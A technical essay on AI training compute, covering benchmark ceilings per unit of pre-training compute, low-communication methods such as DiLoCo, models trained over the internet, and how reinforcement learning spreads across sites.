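According to Infobae, Nvidia's Huang has spoken of 400,000 chips working together on the next model, four times the number for Astra, but gave no date. If such a run lasted as long as Astra's and used all its compute for pre-training, avoidable loss would fall by about 19% under the formula of Gundlach and colleagues. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang's forecast is weak evidence that the gain is worth the price.

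### What score a given amount of compute can reach

Comparing a few famous models leaves too much to chance. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They asked how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after the later training that was usual at the time.

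Their measure is the score that 98% of models with that much compute fall below. They chose this over the very best score because a few odd results distort the maximum. On each test, it follows an S-shaped curve as compute rises:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute. The fitted constants y₀ and L set the bottom and height of the curve, and a and β set its position and steepness. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off.

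They then checked whether the curve moves over time by dividing the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitting a curve to one period and testing it on the next. If better methods raised scores without more compute, too many newer models would lie above the older curve. The table gives the results, with the score the curve allows at 10^24 FLOP.

| Test | Subject | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Movement of the curve |
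|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early on |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the highest score a model can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute has stayed nearly fixed, even as post-training methods have improved. A developer that wants a higher score therefore needs more compute. This conflicts with Hooker's view that size now matters little and is consistent with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute drives scores on MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, however, the same pre-training compute now supports a higher score than it used to.

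Small models show the same contrast, as they have nearly caught up in mathematics but remain well behind on broad knowledge, where a larger model can store more facts. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the start and the end of their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

When Zhang and colleagues added newer models, the mathematics curve rose mainly at the high-compute end and changed little lower down. Yet models with only 13 billion parameters improved greatly. This is likely because developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so a model with few parameters can still have used a lot of compute.

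A more serious problem with reading the rising curve as progress in methods is that the study counts only the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. Adding a large amount of reinforcement learning raises a model's score but not its recorded compute, so the curve appears to move upwards. Some of the rise in mathematics may therefore come from compute that the study does not count. This is less of a problem for the stable tests, where reinforcement learning appears to help less. On MMLU-Pro, models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the curve.

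Leaked test questions are another possible cause, since a model may have seen the answers during training. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with their scores on older problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The study covers mostly publicly downloadable models, which used much less compute than the largest runs. Astra's estimated total is about 1,000 times the 10^24 FLOP in the table. For GPQA, Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to the leading closed models with known compute and found a similar shape. But because an S-curve always levels off, the fit cannot show that real scores will stop rising. The top MMLU-Pro score in the study by Mertens and colleagues was 84.6%, far above what 10^24 FLOP allows.

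*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger theoretical claim that every task has a maximum reliability for models of any size. Errors also accumulate as a model writes, because each token depends on those before it. If such maximums exist, scaling must eventually stop helping on every task, but the ceiling could be close to perfect on some tasks and low on others. The empirical ceilings of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, rise with more compute.

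### Why these comparisons cannot isolate scale

Between GPT-4 and Astra, OpenAI changed the chips, the training text, the model design and the amount of reinforcement learning along with the compute. Any of these could account for part of the 41-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth in research spending also makes the effect of larger training runs harder to isolate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. Most of that pays for experiments, which improve the methods but do not count towards the final model's compute.

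It is unclear what counts as training compute. For example, when a developer trains a small model on text generated by a larger one, Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute used for the larger one.

Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does when it answers. Astra scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest reasoning effort and 43 at its lowest. This 14-point gap within one trained model is more than twice Astra's 6-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing models at different settings may reveal little about their training. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, which leaves almost no room to measure what a larger run would add.

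In a clean test, one developer would train three models with about 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, using text from the same sources and the same method for choosing the settings at each size. The developer would give each model the same later training and the same compute per answer, and would test them all on unpublished questions. It would then repeat the set with ten times as much reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the initial training.

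At Grok 4's cost per operation, the three pre-training runs would cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. A company already planning the largest run would pay only about 11% more to add the two smaller ones. Developers train small models to plan large ones, but they rarely publish the results. The check by Charles and colleagues, one of the more careful public examples, stopped at about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Astra's estimated total.

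Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 0.47 in log-odds for ten times the compute among larger models, and the outcome can be judged against that figure. If each step brings a gain of about that size, the built-in diminishing returns are continuing much as before, and the developer would have to decide whether the gain justifies the cost. A gain close to zero, on questions the models were not already answering reliably, would be evidence of below-trend returns and would remove much of the reason to build very large clusters for training.

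## What is lost when sites synchronise less often

A company with dedicated fibre can synchronise distant sites often, but small operators and volunteers have only ordinary internet connections. Their machines must work separately for longer between synchronisations, and the model may then learn less from the same compute. The size of this loss is one of the main points of dispute about very large clusters.

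The time chips spend waiting for data is a separate problem, since a method can keep every chip busy and still produce a worse model.

### Why ordinary training fails over home internet

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens, in batches of 63 million, make about 235,000 steps. In data-parallel training, every participant would have to send and receive a 32-bit adjustment for each parameter at every step:

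time per step = 2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

For 235,000 steps, that comes to about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. The figure includes only communication.

If the participants exchange results once every 500 steps, they need 470 exchanges, which reduces the total exchange time to about 11 years. If they also send 4 bits per number instead of 32, the total falls to 16 months. Both changes alter what the model learns, so they may reduce its quality.

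### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for synchronising less often is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. One round has six stages:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, known as a replica.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500. These are the inner steps. Chips within a site still combine their adjustments at every inner step, over the site's own fast network.
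3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything the replica learned in the round.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. The software applies the average to the starting parameters as if it were one large training step. This is the outer update. It has momentum, which means that part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over.
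6. Every site replaces its replica with the result and begins the next round.

Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links between sites must be to keep the chips computing at least half the time. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, data-parallel training needs 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needs 4.3 with 100 inner steps between synchronisations and 1.7 with 300. A data centre can easily get such a connection, but 1.7 gigabits per second is 28 times the upload speed of the home user in Epoch AI's example.

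The replicas learn less efficiently because they drift apart during a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that the changes made by different replicas are nearly at right angles to one another. The average of M such changes is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so it has 35% of their length with 8 replicas and would have 1% with 10,000. A larger outer learning rate can make up for this, and Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas. But each replica still contributes only a small part of the shared result.

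### Sending less data, and sending it during training

Basic DiLoCo sends much less data in total, but it sends all of it at the end of a round, while the chips wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Douillard and colleagues used 24 fragments and 24 inner steps, so the replicas exchanged one fragment at every step. The replicas also kept training for two more steps while each fragment was in transit. The chips hardly ever wait, but the shared parameters they receive are slightly out of date.

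Developers can also compress the differences, most simply by rounding each number to fewer bits. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%. With 2 bits it rose by 32%, and with 1 bit by 83%, which made the models useless.

Another way is to send only the largest numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each replica sent 64 out of every 4,096 numbers. Each took 14 bits, of which 2 gave its value and 12 its position. The compression follows directly:

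4,096 × 32 bits ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each replica recorded what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's difference. This correction, called error feedback, probably explains why 2 bits worked here but failed in the other test.

### Splitting a model's layers between machines

DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, and home computers lack the memory for a large one. The alternative is to split the model by layers. One machine runs the first few layers and sends its results to a machine that holds the next few, and so on. The corrections then travel back through the machines in reverse order.

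Alexander Long, founder of Pluralis Research, argued for this approach in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024). One layer of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Long cited an early run that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit-per-second links at about half the normal speed.

Layer splitting sends data far more often than DiLoCo, because machines must pass on their results for every small group of texts. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic at hundreds of megabits per group. Compression is also riskier, since an error in one layer's output affects every layer after it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that cuts this traffic by up to 99% without slowing learning, over links as slow as 80 megabits per second.

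Splitting a model's layers across machines works better for larger models. When the width of a model doubles, the data passing between layers doubles but the arithmetic within each layer quadruples, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing.

### What Google's experiments measured

Charles and colleagues at Google made the most careful comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training. Alongside the data-parallel models used to fit their scaling law, they trained DiLoCo versions with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps and split the same total number of tokens between them. The table gives the difference in loss from data-parallel training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

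| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

More replicas raise the loss, and larger models suffer less. Two replicas even beat data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters upwards.

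DiLoCo with a single replica also beat data-parallel training at every model size. It saves no communication, so its advantage must come from the outer update. A company with one campus could use the outer update too, so one-replica DiLoCo is the fairer baseline for measuring how much splitting training across sites raises the loss. At 10 billion parameters, the loss with 4 replicas was 0.3% higher than with data-parallel training and 0.5% higher than with one replica. By the data-parallel scaling law, closing these gaps would take about 6% and 11% more compute, respectively.

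DiLoCo also works well with larger batches than data-parallel training does, which is an advantage for very large runs. Its best total batch size grows with the number of replicas, and is about twice as large with 8 replicas as with one. More chips can therefore work usefully on the same step, which loosens the limit set by the critical batch size.

### How much extra compute the replicas need

Charles and colleagues summarised their results in one formula for the loss, with N as the number of parameters and M as the number of replicas:

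L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To keep the loss constant as M rises, N must rise by enough to cancel the last term:

N grows as M^(0.0116 / 0.0985) = M^0.118

Compute grows as the square of N under the Chinchilla rule, which gives:

compute grows as M^0.236

Eight replicas therefore need about 1.6 times the compute of one replica to reach the same loss, and 10,000 replicas need about 9 times. Epoch AI, working from the same experiments, estimates 1.5 times for 8 replicas and 6 times for 10,000. In its estimate, compute rises 1.5 times for every eightfold increase in replicas, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.195. The two estimates are close over the range the experiments covered, but the gap widens when they are extrapolated to more replicas.

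| Replicas | Extra compute from the joint formula | Extra compute at Epoch AI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 16 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 8.8 times | 6.0 times |

Charles and colleagues tested at most 8 replicas, and at most 4 for their two largest models. The bottom rows are extrapolations and could be too high or too low.

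### Why the estimate could be too high

The joint formula gives 8 replicas a loss 2.4% higher than one replica at every model size, but in the experiments the gap fell from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion. At the larger size, 8 replicas would need about 35% more compute to match one replica's loss, rather than the 60% implied by the formula. If the gap continued to shrink, it might be very small for a model with trillions of parameters.

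Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate scaling law for each number of replicas. In these fits, loss falls faster with model size when there are more replicas, and DiLoCo eventually reaches a lower loss than data-parallel training, at about 4 billion parameters with 4 replicas and about 10 billion with 8.

The larger runs did not confirm this for 4 replicas. At 4 billion parameters, where the fits predict a tie, the loss was 0.27% higher than with data-parallel training. At 10 billion, they predict a loss 0.35% lower, but it was 0.29% higher. The penalty was already 0.26% at 2.4 billion, so it stopped shrinking even as model size grew fourfold. The larger runs used predicted settings, which could explain gaps this small, but the experiments do not support the idea that the penalty disappears with scale.

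### Why the estimate could be too low

Going from 8 to 10,000 replicas is a very large step, and the formula gives little information about what happens in between. For example, under its companion formula for batch size, the best total batch grows as the number of replicas to the power 0.34. With 10,000 replicas, each would therefore get a batch about 440 times smaller than a single replica training alone would use, and its adjustments would be very noisy.

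Charles and colleagues fitted four formulas for the penalty without the data for 2.4 billion parameters, then tested them on those data. The most accurate formula had an average error a little over half that of the power law. In it, the penalty rises in proportion to the number of replicas, much faster than in the power law. It cannot be right at 10,000 replicas either, because it would make larger models worse than smaller ones. The experiments do not show how the penalty grows beyond 8 replicas.

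Making up for the same excess loss also takes more compute as the loss nears its floor. Under the data-parallel scaling law, which has no floor, offsetting a loss 0.3% too high takes about 6% more compute. Under the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, which has a floor, offsetting the same gap at the compute of Grok 4 would take about 50% more. The two formulas describe different text, so this comparison is only an illustration, but it shows why a penalty that looks negligible in small models may take far more compute to offset in very large ones.

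### Failures in very large clusters

Synchronising at every step also has a drawback. The whole system must pause to reorganise after a failure, even with software like Google's, which drops failed chips and continues. These pauses become more frequent as the cluster grows.

Douillard and colleagues redesigned DiLoCo so that a failure stops only the replica in which it happens. Each replica trains without waiting for the others and sends fragments of its parameters to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. After a short grace period, this program merges whatever has arrived and leaves out any replica that is late or broken. A replica that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a healthy one.

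The researchers simulated how much of the chips' time would go into useful training steps if each chip failed about once a year.

| System | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronised system, stops for repairs | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One synchronised system, drops failed groups | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 replicas | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 80% |
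| 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, a failure would occur about every 13 seconds. Sixteen replicas would do 2.15 times as much useful work as the better of the two synchronised systems. By the joint formula, they would need about 1.9 times as much compute as one replica to reach the same loss, so splitting would reach it slightly sooner. At this scale, splitting could help even on a single campus with a perfect network.

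The result depends heavily on the failure rate, which the researchers set at a severe level. According to Avraham and colleagues, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 5.8 chip-years. At Meta's rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 415,000 chips in the simulation. At that size, the simulated synchronised system does useful work about three quarters of the time, and 16 replicas do so about 97% of the time. The gain would be only about 1.3 times, less than the joint formula's estimate of what is lost by synchronising less often. Newer chips may fail more or less often than Meta's did.

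The researchers only simulated the millions of chips. The real training used thousands, and the models whose quality they compared had at most 9 billion parameters. To test how chip failures affect learning, the team removed data from the training batches as if groups of chips had failed. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with 8 replicas and the failures expected of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 69.7% for the data-parallel model under the same conditions.

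The researchers also tried 16 replicas, twice as many as Charles and colleagues, on a model with 2 billion parameters. Without any failures, its average on text tests was 54.5%, against 55.1% for data-parallel training, and its score on image tests was 33.6%, against 38.2%. These results already include the gain from a new way of merging the replicas, which averages the length and the direction of their changes separately. The team expects larger models and more training tokens to narrow the gap, but did not test this with 16 replicas.

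In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 8 replicas in four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as in one data centre. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers acknowledge that they had not reserved extra bandwidth, whereas a company would for a serious synchronous run.

The same design lets a developer add spare chips partway through a run. In a test that began with 4 replicas and at times rose to 16, training took 62% as long as it would have with 4 throughout. The lowest possible figure was 50%, and the figure for data-parallel training was 80%. For a company without one very large cluster, being able to add chips may be more useful than protection against failures.

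### Models trained over the internet

Several groups have gone beyond experiments and pre-trained whole models over the internet, including the first three in the table. The other three were trained in ordinary data centres. Lidin and colleagues, who built Covenant-72B, tested all six. MMLU is the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text. The compute figures assume six FLOP per parameter per token.

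| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
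| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s. The machines alternated between 100 inner training steps, which took about 38 minutes, and about 8 minutes of synchronising, so the chips computed 82% of the time. INTELLECT-1 used about 70% as much compute as Llama 2 7B and did worse on two tests. Epoch AI puts it at about 98 on its capabilities index, level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period that used similar compute. The comparison with Qwen suggests that INTELLECT-1 lost little by training over the internet, but the two models were built for different purposes.

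Nous Research's Consilience used almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but scored no better than guessing on MMLU, whose questions have four possible answers. Unlike DiLoCo, its method synchronised the machines at every step and sent heavily compressed updates. However, the run had not finished, and the scores come from a rival group.

Covenant-72B is the strongest of these demonstrations. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. A checking program measured whether each participant's update lowered the loss on a sample of text, and merged at most 20 updates per round. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so at least 135 chips were typically at work. At least 70 participated over the whole run.

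Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests and K2 on three, with somewhat less compute than either. Lidin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can approach the quality of ordinary runs. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data and methods since then should have given a 2026 model a clear advantage. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Zhang and colleagues found that the best models trained with 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much compute, reach 56%. Nobody trained the same model on the same data at one site, so the effect of the method can't be separated from differences in data and skill.

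The reported communication time also does not match the reported link speeds. Lidin and colleagues say that participants trained for 20 minutes per round and lost only 70 seconds to communication, so the chips computed 94.5% of the time. They give the links' limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even with 146-fold compression, one update contains about 16 billion bits and would take over two minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 19 others would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. If the stated limits are right, the chips computed only about two thirds of the time.

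Pluralis, Long's company, has chosen to split layers. Epoch AI describes two earlier Pluralis models, called Protocol Models, with 8 billion and 7.5 billion parameters. Volunteers contributed the machines for the second. In 2026, Avraham and colleagues reported on Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Over 40 days, 330 contributors supplied machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

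The software divided Pluralis-8B into seven groups of layers and gave each machine one group, and no participant ever held the whole model. Several machines held the same group, trained it separately and averaged a small part of their parameters in the background. Small programs routed each batch through the fastest machines available and around any that had failed.

The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a data centre with H100s. The team says its final loss was within a small margin of an ordinary run's. In separate tests with 1 billion parameters, training worked with machines that differed in speed by a factor of ten, and quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging. Pluralis-8B is therefore better evidence than Covenant-72B that home computers can take part in pre-training, but it used only about a twentieth as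 much compute as Covenant-72B.

Even Covenant-72B used roughly 2,000 times less compute than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI argues that bandwidth would allow much larger runs. It estimates that stronger compression would make room for a model 8 times the size of INTELLECT-1, which under the Chinchilla rule means 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow another fourfold increase in compute, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4.

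That calculation leaves out the penalty for extra replicas. To do 256 times the work in the same time, INTELLECT-1's network would have to grow from 14 machines to about 3,600. By the joint formula, the extra replicas would multiply the compute needed for a given loss by 3.7, so the run would be equivalent to about 70 times INTELLECT-1's compute instead of 256 times. If each participant contributed hundreds of chips, the network would need fewer replicas and avoid most of this penalty, but few volunteers own that many.

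## How much of training no longer needs one site

Pre-training over slow links loses efficiency because separate machines must keep merging their updates into one model. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because most of its compute goes into running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which machines can do without exchanging data. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training since late 2024, so a single large run on a very large cluster may matter less than it did.

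### How the loop works

Each round has three stages:

1. Copies of the model, called generators, write several attempts at each of many problems.
2. A program scores every attempt, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code.
3. A group of chips, called the trainer, adjusts the model to make good attempts more probable and bad ones less probable.

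In GRPO, a widely used method, the trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = score − average score of all attempts at that problem

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The trainer makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

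According to Epoch AI, generating attempts at problems takes more chip time than updating the model because memory speed limits generation. A model writes one token at a time and must read its parameters from memory for each one, while the trainer can process a whole attempt at once. A generator needs only a copy of the model and a problem, and it sends back a few pages of text.

Distant generators receive each new version of the model late, so they use a copy that is a few updates old. In pre-training, a late adjustment is a problem because the chips calculated it for parameters that have since changed. In reinforcement learning, the old copy only writes the attempts. A correct solution from an old copy is still correct, and the trainer calculates the adjustment using the current model.

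In two sets of experiments, reinforcement learning still worked when the generators used a slightly outdated copy of the model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using generators up to four updates behind, and its scores rose just as they did without any delay. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got their best results with an 8-billion-parameter model when they let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the generators. The generators never stopped to wait for the trainer, which left fewer chips idle. Both models were small, and neither group tested much longer delays on a model as large as the leading ones.

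### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-2 is the largest test of reinforcement learning on scattered machines that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025. Prime Intellect, which had pre-trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. One trusted cluster made all the updates to the model, while contributors around the world ran the generators on more than 800 machines, by Epoch AI's count.

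In each round, the generators wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The cluster then sent out the new model, 62 gigabytes of parameters, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. Even if all 4,096 attempts ran to 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token the generators would send back only about 160 megabytes, or 0.3% of the model's size.

In the main run, collecting enough checked attempts for an update took another 29 minutes. An attempt could therefore reach the trainer about 43 minutes after the trainer had finished the model version that produced it. Each update took about 21 minutes, so the team let the generators run two updates behind.

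Contributors might have cheated by running a smaller, cheaper model. To prevent this, the software recorded a fingerprint of each generator's internal calculations. Trusted machines could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the generator had done the calculations.

Jaghouar and colleagues put the compute for generating attempts at 4 to 4.5 times that for updating the model, so about four fifths of the work happened on the scattered machines. Some of this was deliberate, because the team threw out problems on which every attempt had the same score and generated more until it had a full batch of useful ones.

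The gains were small. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 67.8% on a programming test, compared with 76.6% and 66.1% for QwQ-32B. It did slightly worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room to improve. The run is good evidence that the network worked, but it provides little evidence of how much training across many sites can improve a model.

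Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on 512 Nvidia H200 chips joined by a 400-gigabit-per-second network. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air, a sparse model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the resulting model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME. Because the team also changed the starting model and the training tasks, comparing the result with INTELLECT-2's doesn't isolate the effect of a central cluster.

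Even on this cluster, each generator machine ran as an independent server, and output rose in proportion to the number of machines. The trainer and generators ran on separate chips, and the team says the design can span several clusters.

### How laboratories divide their compute

How much work a developer can move off a large cluster depends on how it divides its compute. The large laboratories disclose little about this, and most public figures are estimates from 2024 and 2025.

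| Division of compute | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Later training compared with pre-training, most models | Before September 2024 | About 1% |
| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% |
| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% |
| OpenAI's compute for research and development | 2024 | About $5 billion |
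| OpenAI's compute for research and development | 2025, projected | About $9 billion |
| Share of OpenAI's compute that served customers | Early 2025 | 44% |

The figures for models before September 2024 and for OpenAI's spending come from Epoch AI. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, comes from Khatri and colleagues, and the one for Grok 4 is Toby Ord's reading of a chart xAI showed at the model's launch. The spending figures are rough too. For 2024, Epoch AI added $3 billion for training models to an assumed $2 billion for research chips.

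Experiments use much more compute than the final training run. Even at Epoch AI's higher cost figure of just under $500 million, GPT-4.5's final run used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If 56% of OpenAI's total compute was left after serving customers, the final run used at most about 6% of the total. Experiments are mostly independent of one another, and answering a customer takes only the chips that hold one copy of the model, so a company can spread both kinds of work over many sites.

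Most experiments don't need a very large cluster, but a developer planning a run on 100,000 chips has to test its software and settings at close to that size. The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has not said how it divided that model's compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

Developers can also improve results by using more compute on each answer, which is known as inference scaling. The model reasons at greater length, or several copies work in parallel. This doesn't require a large training cluster, but the company pays for the extra compute with every answer.

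In October 2025, Ord estimated that ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times more compute per answer. He began with OpenAI's charts of AIME scores for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord worked out the scale from its spacing.

| Change | Compute | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
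| More compute per answer, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| More reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16 points |
| More reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15 points |

Ten times as much reinforcement learning gives half the gain of ten times as much compute per answer, or the same gain as about 3.2 times (√10) as much compute per answer.

Ord checked the ratio by comparing models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's results. On a set of software repairs and a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its results. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used for that model, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase over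 o3 from the pattern he was trying to confirm.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times more pre-training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more compute per answer. By his ratio, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning had given large gains for little compute only because it started from almost nothing, and that inference scaling would have to supply most further gains from compute.

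Ord's numbers also strengthen the case for pre-training. If a million times more reinforcement learning has the same effect as 100 times more pre-training, ten times more has the same effect as about 2.2 times more pre-training. For a developer that spends equally on the two, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the cost of the whole run 5.5-fold, while multiplying pre-training by 2.2 raises it only 1.6-fold. That developer should return to larger pre-training runs, which need closely linked chips more than any other part of training.

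### What newer research adds

Later work agrees with Ord that gains follow the logarithm of compute, at least for a while. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

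Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a substantially higher ceiling. Ord's slopes come from one company's models from 2024 and 2025, and better methods may have improved them since.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model, where the two fits were nearly identical, then continued training to 350 updates. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The extra training only doubled the compute, so the result is weak evidence of what ten or a hundred times more would do.

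Meta's results suggest that reinforcement learning does more than lengthen answers. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of training steps, including on tasks the model had not trained on. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on some tests, including the AIME, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to score higher. This conflicts with the view that the gains come mostly from longer reasoning, but Meta was describing its own product and reported no comparison with Ord's ratio.

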